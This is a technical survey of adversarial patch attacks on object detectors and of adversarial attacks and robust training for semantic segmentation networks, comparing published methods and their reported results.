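Someone can try to hide from a camera by carrying a printed pattern called an adversarial patch. Detectors can be trained on patches much as they are on other attacks, but a good patch takes far longer to compute. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) made a patch, retrained the detector on it, made a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated this for several rounds. The retrained detectors recovered part of the lost performance, but new patches still worked against them.

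### What a patch attacker may change

A patch attacker may use any colours, but only within a small area. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, used patches of 64 by 64 pixels on street pictures of 1,280 by 704, so each patch covered 0.45% of the picture. A per-pixel budget, which limits how much each pixel can change, describes this attack badly. A budget of 8/255 would stop the attacker from turning a black pixel white but allow small changes to the 99.55% of the picture outside the patch. Raising the budget to 255/255 would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

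The pattern must also work without adjustment. PGD computes a new change for every picture, while a printed pattern stays the same as its wearer moves and the light changes. Metzen and colleagues therefore write the aim of training as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\xi\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\big[L(\theta,\,\mathcal{F}(x,\xi,r),\,y)\big]$$

Here ξ is the patch, and the function 𝓕 pastes it into picture x under random conditions r, such as the patch's position. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is taken outside the average, so the attacker must use one patch for all pictures. This limits the attacker, but the inner attack takes a lot of computation because the search has to cover many pictures and the best patch changes whenever the detector's weights do.

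### One round of the experiment

Bayer and colleagues studied only how well YOLOv10 detected people. To make a patch, they froze the detector and started from a random pattern of 256 by 256 pixels. They pasted the pattern onto people in pedestrian photographs, varying its colour, angle, perspective and size. They then adjusted it to lower the detector's confidence that a person was there. Two other loss terms kept the pattern smooth and its colours valid. Each patch took about three and a half hours to make on a single graphics card.

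They then retrained the detector on COCO for 100 passes through the data, giving each person a 25% chance of carrying a patch. If too many people carry patches, the detector may learn to treat the patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there.

A patch made against the ordinary detector is "first-order", one made against the once-retrained detector is "second-order", and so on. The four experiments differ in whether each round adds one patch or three, and in whether retraining uses only the newest patches or all the earlier ones too.

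For testing, Bayer and colleagues made four extra patches per order by the same procedure and kept them out of training. They pasted these patches onto about half the people in COCO's validation images, making each patch half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. In a box 60 pixels wide and 180 high, the patch is a 30-pixel square covering about 8% of the area. Copies could also appear at random places in the image.

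The score is COCO's stricter average precision, computed for people only. The ordinary detector scored 0.59 on clean pictures and 0.52 when plain grey patches replaced the adversarial ones. Covering part of a person therefore lowers the score by 0.07 whatever the patch shows, so only a drop below 0.52 can be attributed to the adversarial pattern.

### Later patches and later detectors

| New patches per round | Earlier patches kept | Patches in the fifth retraining | Retrained detectors on fresh patches | Later patches on ordinary detectors |
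|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 | Weak against nearly all orders | Slightly weaker after the second order |
| 3 | No | 3 | Better on the newest order, worse again on the one before | Much weaker after the second order |
| 1 | Yes | 5 | Better, without the relapse | Stronger, unevenly |
| 3 | Yes | 15 | Best overall | Stronger, unevenly |

When each round used one patch and no earlier patches, scores averaged about 0.42, which is 0.10 below the grey control, and were about 0.36 at worst, 0.16 below it. Every retrained detector still beat the ordinary one against first-order patches. Clean performance hardly fell, staying at 0.58 or 0.59 through all five retrainings.

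A different problem appeared when each round used three patches. Retraining a detector on second-order patches made it more resistant to fresh second-order patches, but retraining it next on only third-order patches undid some of that gain. The same happened at each order from the first to the fourth. Keeping all the earlier patches in training prevented the loss.

Second-order patches did clearly more damage than first-order ones. Later patches continued to get stronger only in the experiments that retained earlier patches, and Bayer and colleagues described that trend as "wavy". They saw the same pattern when they tested the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from four generations of YOLO. This is plausible because a detector that has seen only the latest patch still has old weaknesses, which a new patch can exploit without being stronger in general.

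Later detectors were harder to fool on average in all four experiments, though Bayer and colleagues say this cautiously. When earlier patches were kept, three patches per round worked better than one, but the reason is less clear. The detectors may have been more robust, or the patches made against them may have been weaker. Bayer and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing a lower average precision on the 21 ordinary detectors for orders 3, 4 and 6. But lower precision normally means a stronger patch, so the evidence as they describe it seems to count against that explanation.

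### Why recovery was only partial

Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches. Their experiment supports this only for training on a small, fixed set of patches. They finished the patches before retraining began, instead of recomputing them at every step, and showed the detector the same one to fifteen patterns for 100 passes. The detector could lower its loss by learning to cope with those particular patterns. This could explain why it helped to use more patches and to keep old ones.

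The training patches also differed from the ones the attacker made. They were 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of the box, with no rotation or colour changes, whereas the attacker optimised patches at 30% to 60% and the test used 50%. Bayer and colleagues cite the size mismatch and the use of different datasets for making patches and for training as reasons for caution. They also did not use an adversarially trained backbone, which had made a large difference against per-pixel attacks. *PBCAT* points out that nobody had released one for the YOLO family.

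The time needed to make patches limited the number of rounds. Three training patches and four test patches take about a day to make, not including retraining. Six orders of patches are too few to tell whether repeated attack and retraining would reach a stable state.

### Updating the patches during training

Metzen and colleagues had already found a cheaper way to keep patches up to date. Their method, meta adversarial training, stores a collection of patches and improves them alongside the detector. Each training step picks a stored patch, improves it with a few gradient steps against the current weights, and trains the model on the result. The stored copy then moves part of the way towards the improved one:

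$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi^{(K)}$$

Ξ is the stored patch, ξ⁽ᴷ⁾ is the same patch after K gradient steps, and σ is 0.25. If a stored colour value is 100 and the gradient steps raise it to 140, the new stored value is 110. The weights change little from one step to the next, so a stored patch is always a good starting point and K can be small. Each patch has its own step size and its own wrong target class, so that the patches don't all become alike.

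With K gradient steps, this takes about as much computation as PGD training with K steps. Training a classifier on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, took about two days, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. The classifier kept 53% accuracy under the strongest patch, which covered 14% of the picture, and had 59% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 55% for the ordinary classifier. An attack that uses no gradients was no more effective, which is evidence against gradient masking.

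The traffic-light test used YOLOv3 and patches that never overlapped a light. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) explains that this restriction is realistic because an attacker can't cover a traffic light or put stickers on its important parts, and the same patch has to work whichever colour is showing. The scores are mean average precision over four classes, with a lenient overlap threshold of 0.1.

| Training | Clean | Strongest patch |
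|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Universal adversarial training (one patch, one step) | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Meta, 1 stored patch, 1 step | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Meta, 10 stored patches, 1 step | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Meta, 10 stored patches, 3 steps | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| The same, starting from pieces of real pictures | 0.41 | 0.38 |

As with YOLOv10, several patches were better than one. The number of patches isn't the only factor, though, because the older universal method also keeps a single patch and reached 0.26.

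The recovery from 0.09 to 0.38 was far better than anything Bayer and colleagues achieved, but the task was easier. A patch beside a traffic light leaves the light fully visible, whereas a patch on a person hides part of the person. Most of the damage also came from false detections. The ordinary detector's recall, the share of real lights it found, fell only from 0.47 to 0.37.

Scores also depended heavily on the test patch. The detector trained with the universal method scored 0.40 against patches that started from random noise and 0.26 against smoother ones. Bayer and colleagues made all their test patches with the same procedure as their training patches, so their scores could be too high.

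### Patches unlike those in training

*PBCAT* tests this more severely, with clothing covered in an adversarial pattern. Its training starts from a robust backbone. It pastes a patch at a random place on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds a change of at most 4/255 to the whole picture. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 for detecting people under white-box attacks.

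| Training | Patch on a person | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Small changes to the whole picture only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Both, whole patch | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Both, selected squares (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone didn't help even against patches, possibly because the training patches could change each colour value by at most 64/255, far less than a real patch can. The full method scored slightly lower on clean images than the ordinary detector (95.4 against 96.2). Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for whole-picture training. Results with other detectors were uneven. DN-DETR, for example, scored 56.8 on camouflage clothing but only 16.8 on the other pattern.

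Many defences leave the detector unchanged and try to find and remove the patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, retrained three such defences on a much more varied collection of patches and tested them on two types left out of that collection. Retraining raised AP50 for people with SAC, which marks the patch area and blanks it out, from 4.2 to 71.3 on the first type and from 34.3 to 64.5 on the second. Ad-YOLO, which alternates between optimising patches and training the defence, much as Bayer and colleagues did, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 and from 8.2 to 37.5.

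These gains may not hold against an attacker who knows the defence. *PBCAT* reports adaptive attacks on ten other patch defences, including the original SAC and Ad-YOLO, and none of these defences scored above 6.0 on either kind of clothing.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers to tell whether a picture contains a patch, using one of ten patches at a time, and then tested them on all ten. The best classifiers recognised the patch they had trained on with about 99% accuracy. On the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO pictures and 76.9% on ImageNet pictures. It came from a different classifier, since the ones that did best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on new ones. The study tested recognising patches rather than finding people despite them, but it shows how easily a defence can learn one patch's pattern without learning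 to recognise patches in general.

### From digital tests to printed patches

Bayer and colleagues added their patches to images digitally and did not print any. *PBCAT* justifies such tests by arguing that patches usually work less well once printed, so a defence that passes the digital test should do even better in the physical world.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) found that whether printed or digital patches succeed more often depends on the viewpoint. They attached printed patches to seven objects, such as road signs and a laptop, photographed them from many positions, and compared the results with digital patches warped to the same views. From within a metre and more than 45 degrees off centre, the printed patches succeeded 0.19% of the time and the digital ones 59.85%. From within a metre and nearly head-on, the printed patches succeeded 62.57% of the time and the digital ones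 50.02%. The target was an image classifier, so the figures may not carry over to detectors, but they show that a digital test isn't always harder for the model than a physical one.

Digital tests can also favour a patch placement that works less well in print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. In the digital test, the strips lowered the detector's objectness score by 85.5% and the roof patch lowered it by 72.6%. When printed and filmed from about 40 metres up, the strips lowered the score by 25% to 57% and the roof patch by 66% to 80%. Part of this disagreement comes from the measure, since the roof patch was already slightly more effective in the digital test by mean average precision, which fell from 56.22 without a patch to 5.98 with the roof patch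 and 7.46 with the strips.

Their control, a random unoptimised pattern on the roof, had a more striking effect than the grey control for YOLOv10. It cut mean average precision to 20.01, a drop over 70% as large as the one the optimised patch caused. Without such a control, researchers testing printed patches can mistake the effect of covering an object for a successful attack. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a laboratory test that includes both a blank screen and random noise for this reason.

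There is less evidence on defences against printed patches. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to nine metres. The patches did less damage at longer distances, and the defences did worst at angles within 30 degrees of head-on. Most defences that worked in the digital tests also worked on the photographs, but PAD, one of the best in the digital tests, did worse on the photographs than several others because it often mistook people for patches. The physical evidence for *PBCAT* is four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The trained detector found the people in most frames.

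## Semantic segmentation: defences that failed stronger tests and training that survived them

The first adversarial training methods for semantic segmentation seemed to give networks moderate robustness with almost no loss of clean performance. Longer and better-designed attacks later cut those networks' scores to nearly zero. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, developed a harder test and trained networks that kept much of their accuracy under it. They started from a robust backbone, as Li and colleagues did with detectors. A later re-test suggests that under attack even these networks lose small objects while still segmenting large ones.

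### DDC-AT and the number of attack steps

An attack on an image changes the predicted class of some pixels but not others. Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) built their method, DDC-AT, on this difference in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. They argued that pixels whose predicted class changes tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, and that a network has trouble learning them together with attacked pixels.

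During training, the network has three sets of output layers, or branches, on top of a shared backbone. The main branch learns from every pixel of the attacked images, plus the clean pixels whose predicted class stays the same under attack. The auxiliary branch learns from the clean pixels whose class changes, and the mask branch learns to assign each clean pixel to one of the other two. As training goes on, fewer pixels change class under attack, so nearly all end up in the main branch. Developers then discard the other branches, and the network takes no longer to run than an ordinary one.

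Each training batch is half clean and half attacked images, a mix that earlier researchers used to train image classifiers on large datasets. The attack used during training takes three steps, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

Xu and colleagues tested DDC-AT on PASCAL VOC segmentation, which has 20 object classes and a background class. PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, reached a clean mIoU of 76.0% with DDC-AT and 76.9% with ordinary training. Under a six-step attack, the DDC-AT network scored 33.8% and the ordinary one 5.4%. Half-clean training without the extra branches gave 27.9%. They also reported that using 10 or 20 steps instead changed the average score by at most 2.5 points, so six steps seemed to be enough.

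In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran longer PGD attacks on the published DDC-AT weights and got a different result. With the same budget, mIoU was 28.5% after 10 steps, 19.0% after 20, 14.3% after 40 and 10.5% after 100.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide for the attack

An attacker has to change only one prediction to fool an image classifier, but a segmentation network predicts a class for every pixel. For a PASCAL VOC image cropped to 473 by 473 pixels, the attacker has to make as many as possible of 223,729 predictions wrong with a single altered image. PGD sums the losses over all pixels and follows the gradient of the total. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the pixel's correct class.

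This loss has no upper limit, and its gradient is largest for the pixels that are already most wrong. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gradient with respect to that class's score has a size of 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the size is 0.99. The second pixel therefore has about ten times as much influence on the attack's next step, although making it more wrong does not help the attacker. The total loss can keep rising without any more pixels becoming misclassified.

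Gu and colleagues' attack, SegPGD, gives the two groups of pixels different weights:

$$L_t = (1-\lambda_t)\sum_{\text{correct pixels}} L_j \;+\; \lambda_t\sum_{\text{wrong pixels}} L_k, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here t is the current step and T the total number. In a ten-step attack, misclassified pixels have a weight of 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the sixth and 0.45 at the last. Ignoring them throughout works less well, because later steps can make them correct again.

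*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaced this sharp division with a gradual one. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which equals the correct class's probability divided by the length of the vector of probabilities. If the first of three classes is correct, a pixel with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.88, and a pixel with 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 gets 0.06.

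Croce and colleagues proposed three more losses. Masked cross-entropy sets the loss of wrong pixels to zero. A second version of it also balances the classes, as explained below. The third loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the predicted probabilities **p** with the correct answer **e** (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) by measuring how far each is from their average **m**:

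$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{m}) + \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{e}\,\|\,\mathbf{m})\big], \qquad \mathbf{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{e})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction for a pixel becomes more wrong. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the correct class's score for a two-class network.

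| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (clearly right) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 (barely right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.001 (very wrong) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.003 |

Only the proportions within a column matter, because the attack sums the pixels' gradients and uses only the sign of the result. Misclassified pixels dominate that sum under cross-entropy. Under Jensen-Shannon, the pixels that are easiest to flip have the most influence, but misclassified pixels keep a little, which helps stop them from flipping back.

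Masked cross-entropy made the stronger attack at large budgets, and Jensen-Shannon at small ones. On one of Croce and colleagues' robust networks, masked cross-entropy left 31.5% of pixels correct at a budget of 12/255, and Jensen-Shannon left 38.6%. At 4/255 the figures were 89.2% and 88.7%. Croce and colleagues suggest that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return, so the attack can safely ignore them.

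### Attacking mIoU

Pixel accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class. Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and an attack makes the network label every pixel as road. Accuracy is still 90%. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels correctly labelled as a class, divided by the number that either the prediction or the ground truth assigns to that class. It is 90/100 for road and 0/10 for pedestrians, so the mean over the two classes (mIoU) is 45%.

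An attacker who wants to lower mIoU has a difficulty, though. The standard score pools the whole test set, so the effect of changing one picture depends on all the others. Croce and colleagues avoided this by attacking an upper bound. For any class s, count the pixels that the network correctly labels as s ("correct"), the pixels of other classes that it also labels as s ("false") and the pixels of class s that it labels as something else ("missed"). Leaving the false ones out of the denominator can only raise the score:

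$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{false}+\text{missed}} \;\le\; \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{missed}} = \frac{\text{correct}}{N}$$

The left-hand side is the intersection over union for the class. N is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, so the right-hand side is the accuracy on that class. Averaging both sides over the classes shows that mIoU can't exceed the average class accuracy. In the example, the class accuracies are 100% and 0%, so the bound is 50%, and the true mIoU is 45%.

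The bound is easier to attack because it is a sum over pixels, so the attack can treat each picture separately. Each correct pixel of class s counts for 1/N. Croce and colleagues use these weights in the class-balanced version of masked cross-entropy, taking N from the training set so that the attack needs no information about the test set. With the class sizes in the example, a pedestrian pixel has nine times the weight of a road pixel.

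### The SEA test

Even with better losses, the search sometimes got stuck. Accuracy always fell to zero if the perturbation budget was large enough, which suggested that the gradients were sound and the problem was in the search. Croce and colleagues therefore start each attack with a larger budget than the test allows and then shrink it. For a test at 8/255, the attack takes 90 steps at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255, and clips the perturbation to the new limit each time the budget shrinks. The steps use AutoAttack's version of PGD.

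The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs 300 such steps with each of the three losses. To find the worst-case accuracy, it keeps the most damaging result for each image. That isn't possible for mIoU, so SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the test set. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall mIoU. After five to ten rounds, no switch lowers it further.

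The table compares SEA with the two older attacks, each of which also had 300 steps per picture. The figures are pixel accuracies.

| Network | Clean | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 92.8% | 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Croce and colleagues' robust network, PASCAL VOC | 92.7% | 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| The same | 92.7% | 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
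| The same | 92.7% | 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Two-step adversarial training, ADE20K | 73.4% | 0.5/255 | 46.5% | 41.1% | 27.5% |

DDC-AT has no useful robustness even at a quarter of the perturbation budget it trained with. SegPGD with enough steps had already reduced its accuracy to 3.9%, so SEA was hardly needed to discover this. SEA makes a larger difference for networks that are partly robust at the tested budget, such as those in the last two rows.

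The ranking of the older attacks is also in doubt. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD beats SegPGD by a significant margin, but in Croce and colleagues' tests CosPGD did not beat SegPGD at any budget on any of six networks. Croce and colleagues had to implement both attacks from the published descriptions, with some advice from CosPGD's inventors, so a difference in implementation could explain the disagreement.

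All three parts of SEA use gradients, so SEA could overestimate the robustness of a network that masks them. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack for this reason, but Croce and colleagues left designing one for segmentation to later work. They tried transfer attacks on one of their robust networks. At 8/255, the stronger of two transfer attacks left 63.1% of pixels correct, compared with 33.3% for SEA. When a network masks its gradients, transfer attacks are often stronger than gradient-based ones.

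### Training from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues call their training method PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training). It starts with a backbone from a robust ImageNet classifier and segmentation layers with random weights. It then trains the whole network using standard PGD training with cross-entropy at a budget of 4/255, attacking every training image. The network also learns the background as a separate class, since an attacker may target background pixels too.

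The table gives results for UPerNet, a more recent segmentation network than PSPNet, with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. An epoch is one pass through the training images. "Cost" is epochs × (attack steps + 1), so it is 50 for 50 epochs of ordinary training, which has no attack steps. Each result is pixel accuracy followed by mIoU, in per cent, and the attack is SEA.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
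|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

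With two attack steps and 50 epochs, adversarial training worked only when the network started from a robust backbone. Under attack at 4/255, that network classified 86.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 2.6% for the network that started from an ordinary backbone. The same number of steps and epochs is enough to train a robust classifier on ImageNet, so robust segmentation is harder to train.

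With longer training, however, 300 epochs with five attack steps, the network that started from an ordinary backbone nearly matched the five-step PIR-AT network except at 12/255, where it classified 23.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 28.1% for PIR-AT. On PASCAL VOC, the main benefit of a ready-made robust backbone is therefore that the network needs a sixth as much training.

Li and colleagues' detectors did not catch up in this way, but the two experiments differ in too many respects to say why.

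As in detection, a better backbone gives a more robust network. With PIR-AT, PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 81.5% of pixels correct at 4/255, and UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone kept 88.6%. On ImageNet, the two backbones had 35.0% and 49.5% robust accuracy at the same budget. The segmentation layers also differ, so the backbone may not explain the whole gap.

ADE20K, which has 150 classes of objects and surfaces, is much harder. Croce and colleagues believe their networks were the first robust ones for it.

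| Network on ADE20K | Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 32 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 |
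| Segmenter | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 67.7 / 26.8 | 49.0 / 11.1 |
| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 128 | 69.1 / 28.7 | 55.3 / 14.9 |

Starting from a robust backbone helped both UPerNet and Segmenter, a transformer-based model with less than half as many parameters. UPerNet was more robust after 32 epochs from a robust backbone than after 128 epochs from an ordinary one. The experiments don't include a much longer run from an ordinary backbone, so it isn't clear whether such a network would catch up here too.

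Croce and colleagues say that their gains in robustness do not reduce clean performance much, which is true on PASCAL VOC but not on ADE20K. On PASCAL VOC, clean mIoU is 77.2% with ordinary training and 75.2% with five-step PIR-AT. On ADE20K, it falls from 41.1% to 31.7%, almost a quarter, and an attack at 4/255 removes nearly half of the remainder. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which collects published results for several robust segmentation networks, concludes that such networks still fall well short of being reliable under attack.

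### Mixing clean and attacked pictures

DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, the training method of Gu and colleagues, use batches in which half the images are clean. PIR-AT doesn't, and two re-tests suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested PSPNet on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes. Some of their attacks ignore the network's final output and search for a perturbation that makes the backbone's features resemble a random vector, so that the later layers receive no useful information. These feature attacks were crucial for exposing the weakness of the DDC-AT defence, and Halmosi and Jelasity took this as evidence that DDC-AT had only obscured its gradients. Networks trained only on attacked images were far more robust but performed worse on clean images.

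In the larger re-test, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity tested 22 defended networks. They ran ten attacks on every image at 8/255, including an earlier version of SEA with four losses, and kept the most damaging result. Since the SegPGD-AT weights were not public, they trained their own SegPGD-AT models with the inventors' code. The table gives their PSPNet results in per cent, with each clean score followed by the score under attack.

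| Inner attack | Share of batch attacked | PASCAL VOC accuracy | PASCAL VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | Half | 91.42 / 0.00 | 67.53 / 0.00 | 92.80 / 0.01 | 63.90 / 0.01 |
| PGD | Half | 91.23 / 0.51 | 66.73 / 0.06 | 92.52 / 0.03 | 61.85 / 0.04 |
| SegPGD | Half | 88.19 / 0.19 | 51.59 / 0.02 | 91.77 / 0.01 | 59.71 / 0.01 |
| PGD | All | 79.26 / 39.25 | 24.31 / 5.37 | 83.83 / 51.45 | 32.74 / 16.37 |
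| SegPGD | All | 79.12 / 46.15 | 23.27 / 5.88 | 83.32 / 69.84 | 31.19 / 20.29 |

Every network trained on half-clean batches scored almost zero. Halmosi and colleagues also found that these networks withstood perturbations of up to about 0.5/255, compared with about 0.25/255 for ordinary networks. Both limits are smaller than a single colour level, so the difference has no practical value.

Neither re-test explains why training partly on clean pictures reduces robustness so much. One possibility is that the network can lower its average loss by doing well on the clean half and learning to obstruct a weak three-step attack on the other half, without becoming robust.

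Attacking every training picture doesn't guarantee robustness either. Croce and colleagues' two-step run did this and ended with 2.6% accuracy. The networks in the last two rows of the table also perform poorly. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in PASCAL VOC, so a network that labelled everything as background would be 74% accurate, only five points below these two. On object pixels alone, the network trained with PGD got 40.59% right on clean pictures and 8.15% under attack.

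Halmosi and colleagues conclude that making a model robust lowers its clean performance, and that earlier papers missed this because their tests were weak. The size of the drop depends heavily on the settings, though. With the same PSPNet design, PIR-AT had a clean mIoU of 68.9% in Croce and colleagues' own tests, which used a robust backbone, five attack steps and half the training budget. Neither group tried half-clean batches with a robust backbone, so it is not known whether the backbone could make up for using such batches.

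### Are small objects sacrificed?

The ten attacks did little more damage to PIR-AT than SEA had. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, Halmosi and colleagues measured 71.84% accuracy and 32.79% mIoU for the UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Croce and colleagues had reported 71.7% and 34.6% under SEA. The two groups prepared the images differently, so the agreement is good evidence that SEA's figures are reliable for these networks.

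Halmosi and colleagues object to the standard score, class-wise mIoU, because it adds up the pixels of each class over all the images before dividing, so one large object can outweigh many small ones. They also computed an image-wise mIoU, which scores each image separately and averages the results.

The two measures give different scores if we add a second picture to the earlier one, which had 90 road pixels and 10 lost pedestrian pixels. The second has 10 road pixels and a large pedestrian of 90 pixels, all labelled correctly. Over both pictures, the network finds 90 of the 100 pedestrian pixels, an intersection over union of 90%. For road it is 100 out of 110, or 91%, so class-wise mIoU is about 90%. The image-wise score is the average of 45% for the first picture and 100% for the second, which is 72.5%. Losing the small pedestrian therefore lowers the class-wise score by about 10 points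 and the image-wise score by 27.5.

For the same PIR-AT network, the attacks lowered class-wise mIoU from 72.09% to 32.79% but image-wise mIoU from 74.07% to 13.20%. Halmosi and colleagues infer that the network learns to be robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. Their example images fit this, since the attack removes small birds completely from the predicted segmentation but leaves much of a large bird. Li and colleagues' detectors were similarly weak on small objects.

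The fall to 13.20% probably exaggerates the problem. According to the supplement, the attack that lowered accuracy least, out of ten, left 92.37% of pixels correct, compared with 92.75% on clean pictures. Yet under that attack, as under the other nine, image-wise mIoU was at most 20.02%. An attack that lowers pixel accuracy so little can't have made the model miss most of the small objects in the test set.

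How the score counts absent classes might explain this. If a few stray pixels in a picture of a bird are labelled "dog", the dog class may enter that picture's average with a score of zero. The average would then be 67% instead of 100%, even with perfect scores for bird and background, and stray pixels from several absent classes would lower it much further. In that case, part of the drop reflects small scattered errors.

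The test was also harsh because Halmosi and colleagues attacked the network at 8/255, although it had trained at 4/255. They didn't report image-wise scores at the smaller budget.

### Stronger attacks inside training

Croce and colleagues tried their new SEA losses in adversarial training and saw no improvement over cross-entropy, even though these losses, like SegPGD, find more damaging pictures than plain PGD. They consider this unsurprising for Jensen-Shannon, which has almost no gradient for pixels that are very wrong. That helps an attack, because those pixels no longer need to be changed, but it hurts training, because they are the ones the network most needs to correct. In the two-class example above, a pixel with a probability of 0.001 for the correct class has a gradient of about 1 with cross-entropy and 0.003 with Jensen-Shannon.

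This argument applies when the same loss guides both the inner attack and the weight updates. It doesn't rule out SegPGD-AT's approach, which uses a stronger loss for the attack and cross-entropy for the weight updates. Gu and colleagues considered a strong inner attack essential because single-step attacks are too weak to train a robust segmentation network.

The evidence on whether SegPGD helps is mixed. Gu and colleagues tested PSPNet on Cityscapes with 100-step PGD. Replacing PGD with SegPGD in three-step training raised mIoU from 4.0% to 13.0%, but in seven-step training it raised mIoU only from 22.8% to 23.1%. They left half the images in each training batch clean, so stronger attacks would probably have reduced all four scores to near zero. When Halmosi and colleagues attacked every training image, SegPGD raised mIoU under attack by about four points on Cityscapes and by half a point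 on PASCAL VOC.

By contrast, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, found that networks trained with SegPGD scored below networks trained with PGD in seven of their eight comparisons under 20-step PGD.

Their own method, EroSeg-AT, uses an inner attack that spreads from the least certain pixels to the rest. It begins with pixels that the network labels correctly with a confidence below 0.8, then raises this threshold at every step, to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98. Object pixels have a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. The idea is that a segmentation network uses neighbouring pixels to correct isolated errors, and that this correction fails once enough neighbours are wrong.

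EroSeg-AT did best in almost every comparison, though often by a small margin. With three-step EroSeg-AT training on PASCAL VOC, a DeepLabv3 network scored 73.5% on clean images and 21.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 72.4% and 21.1% for the best earlier method.

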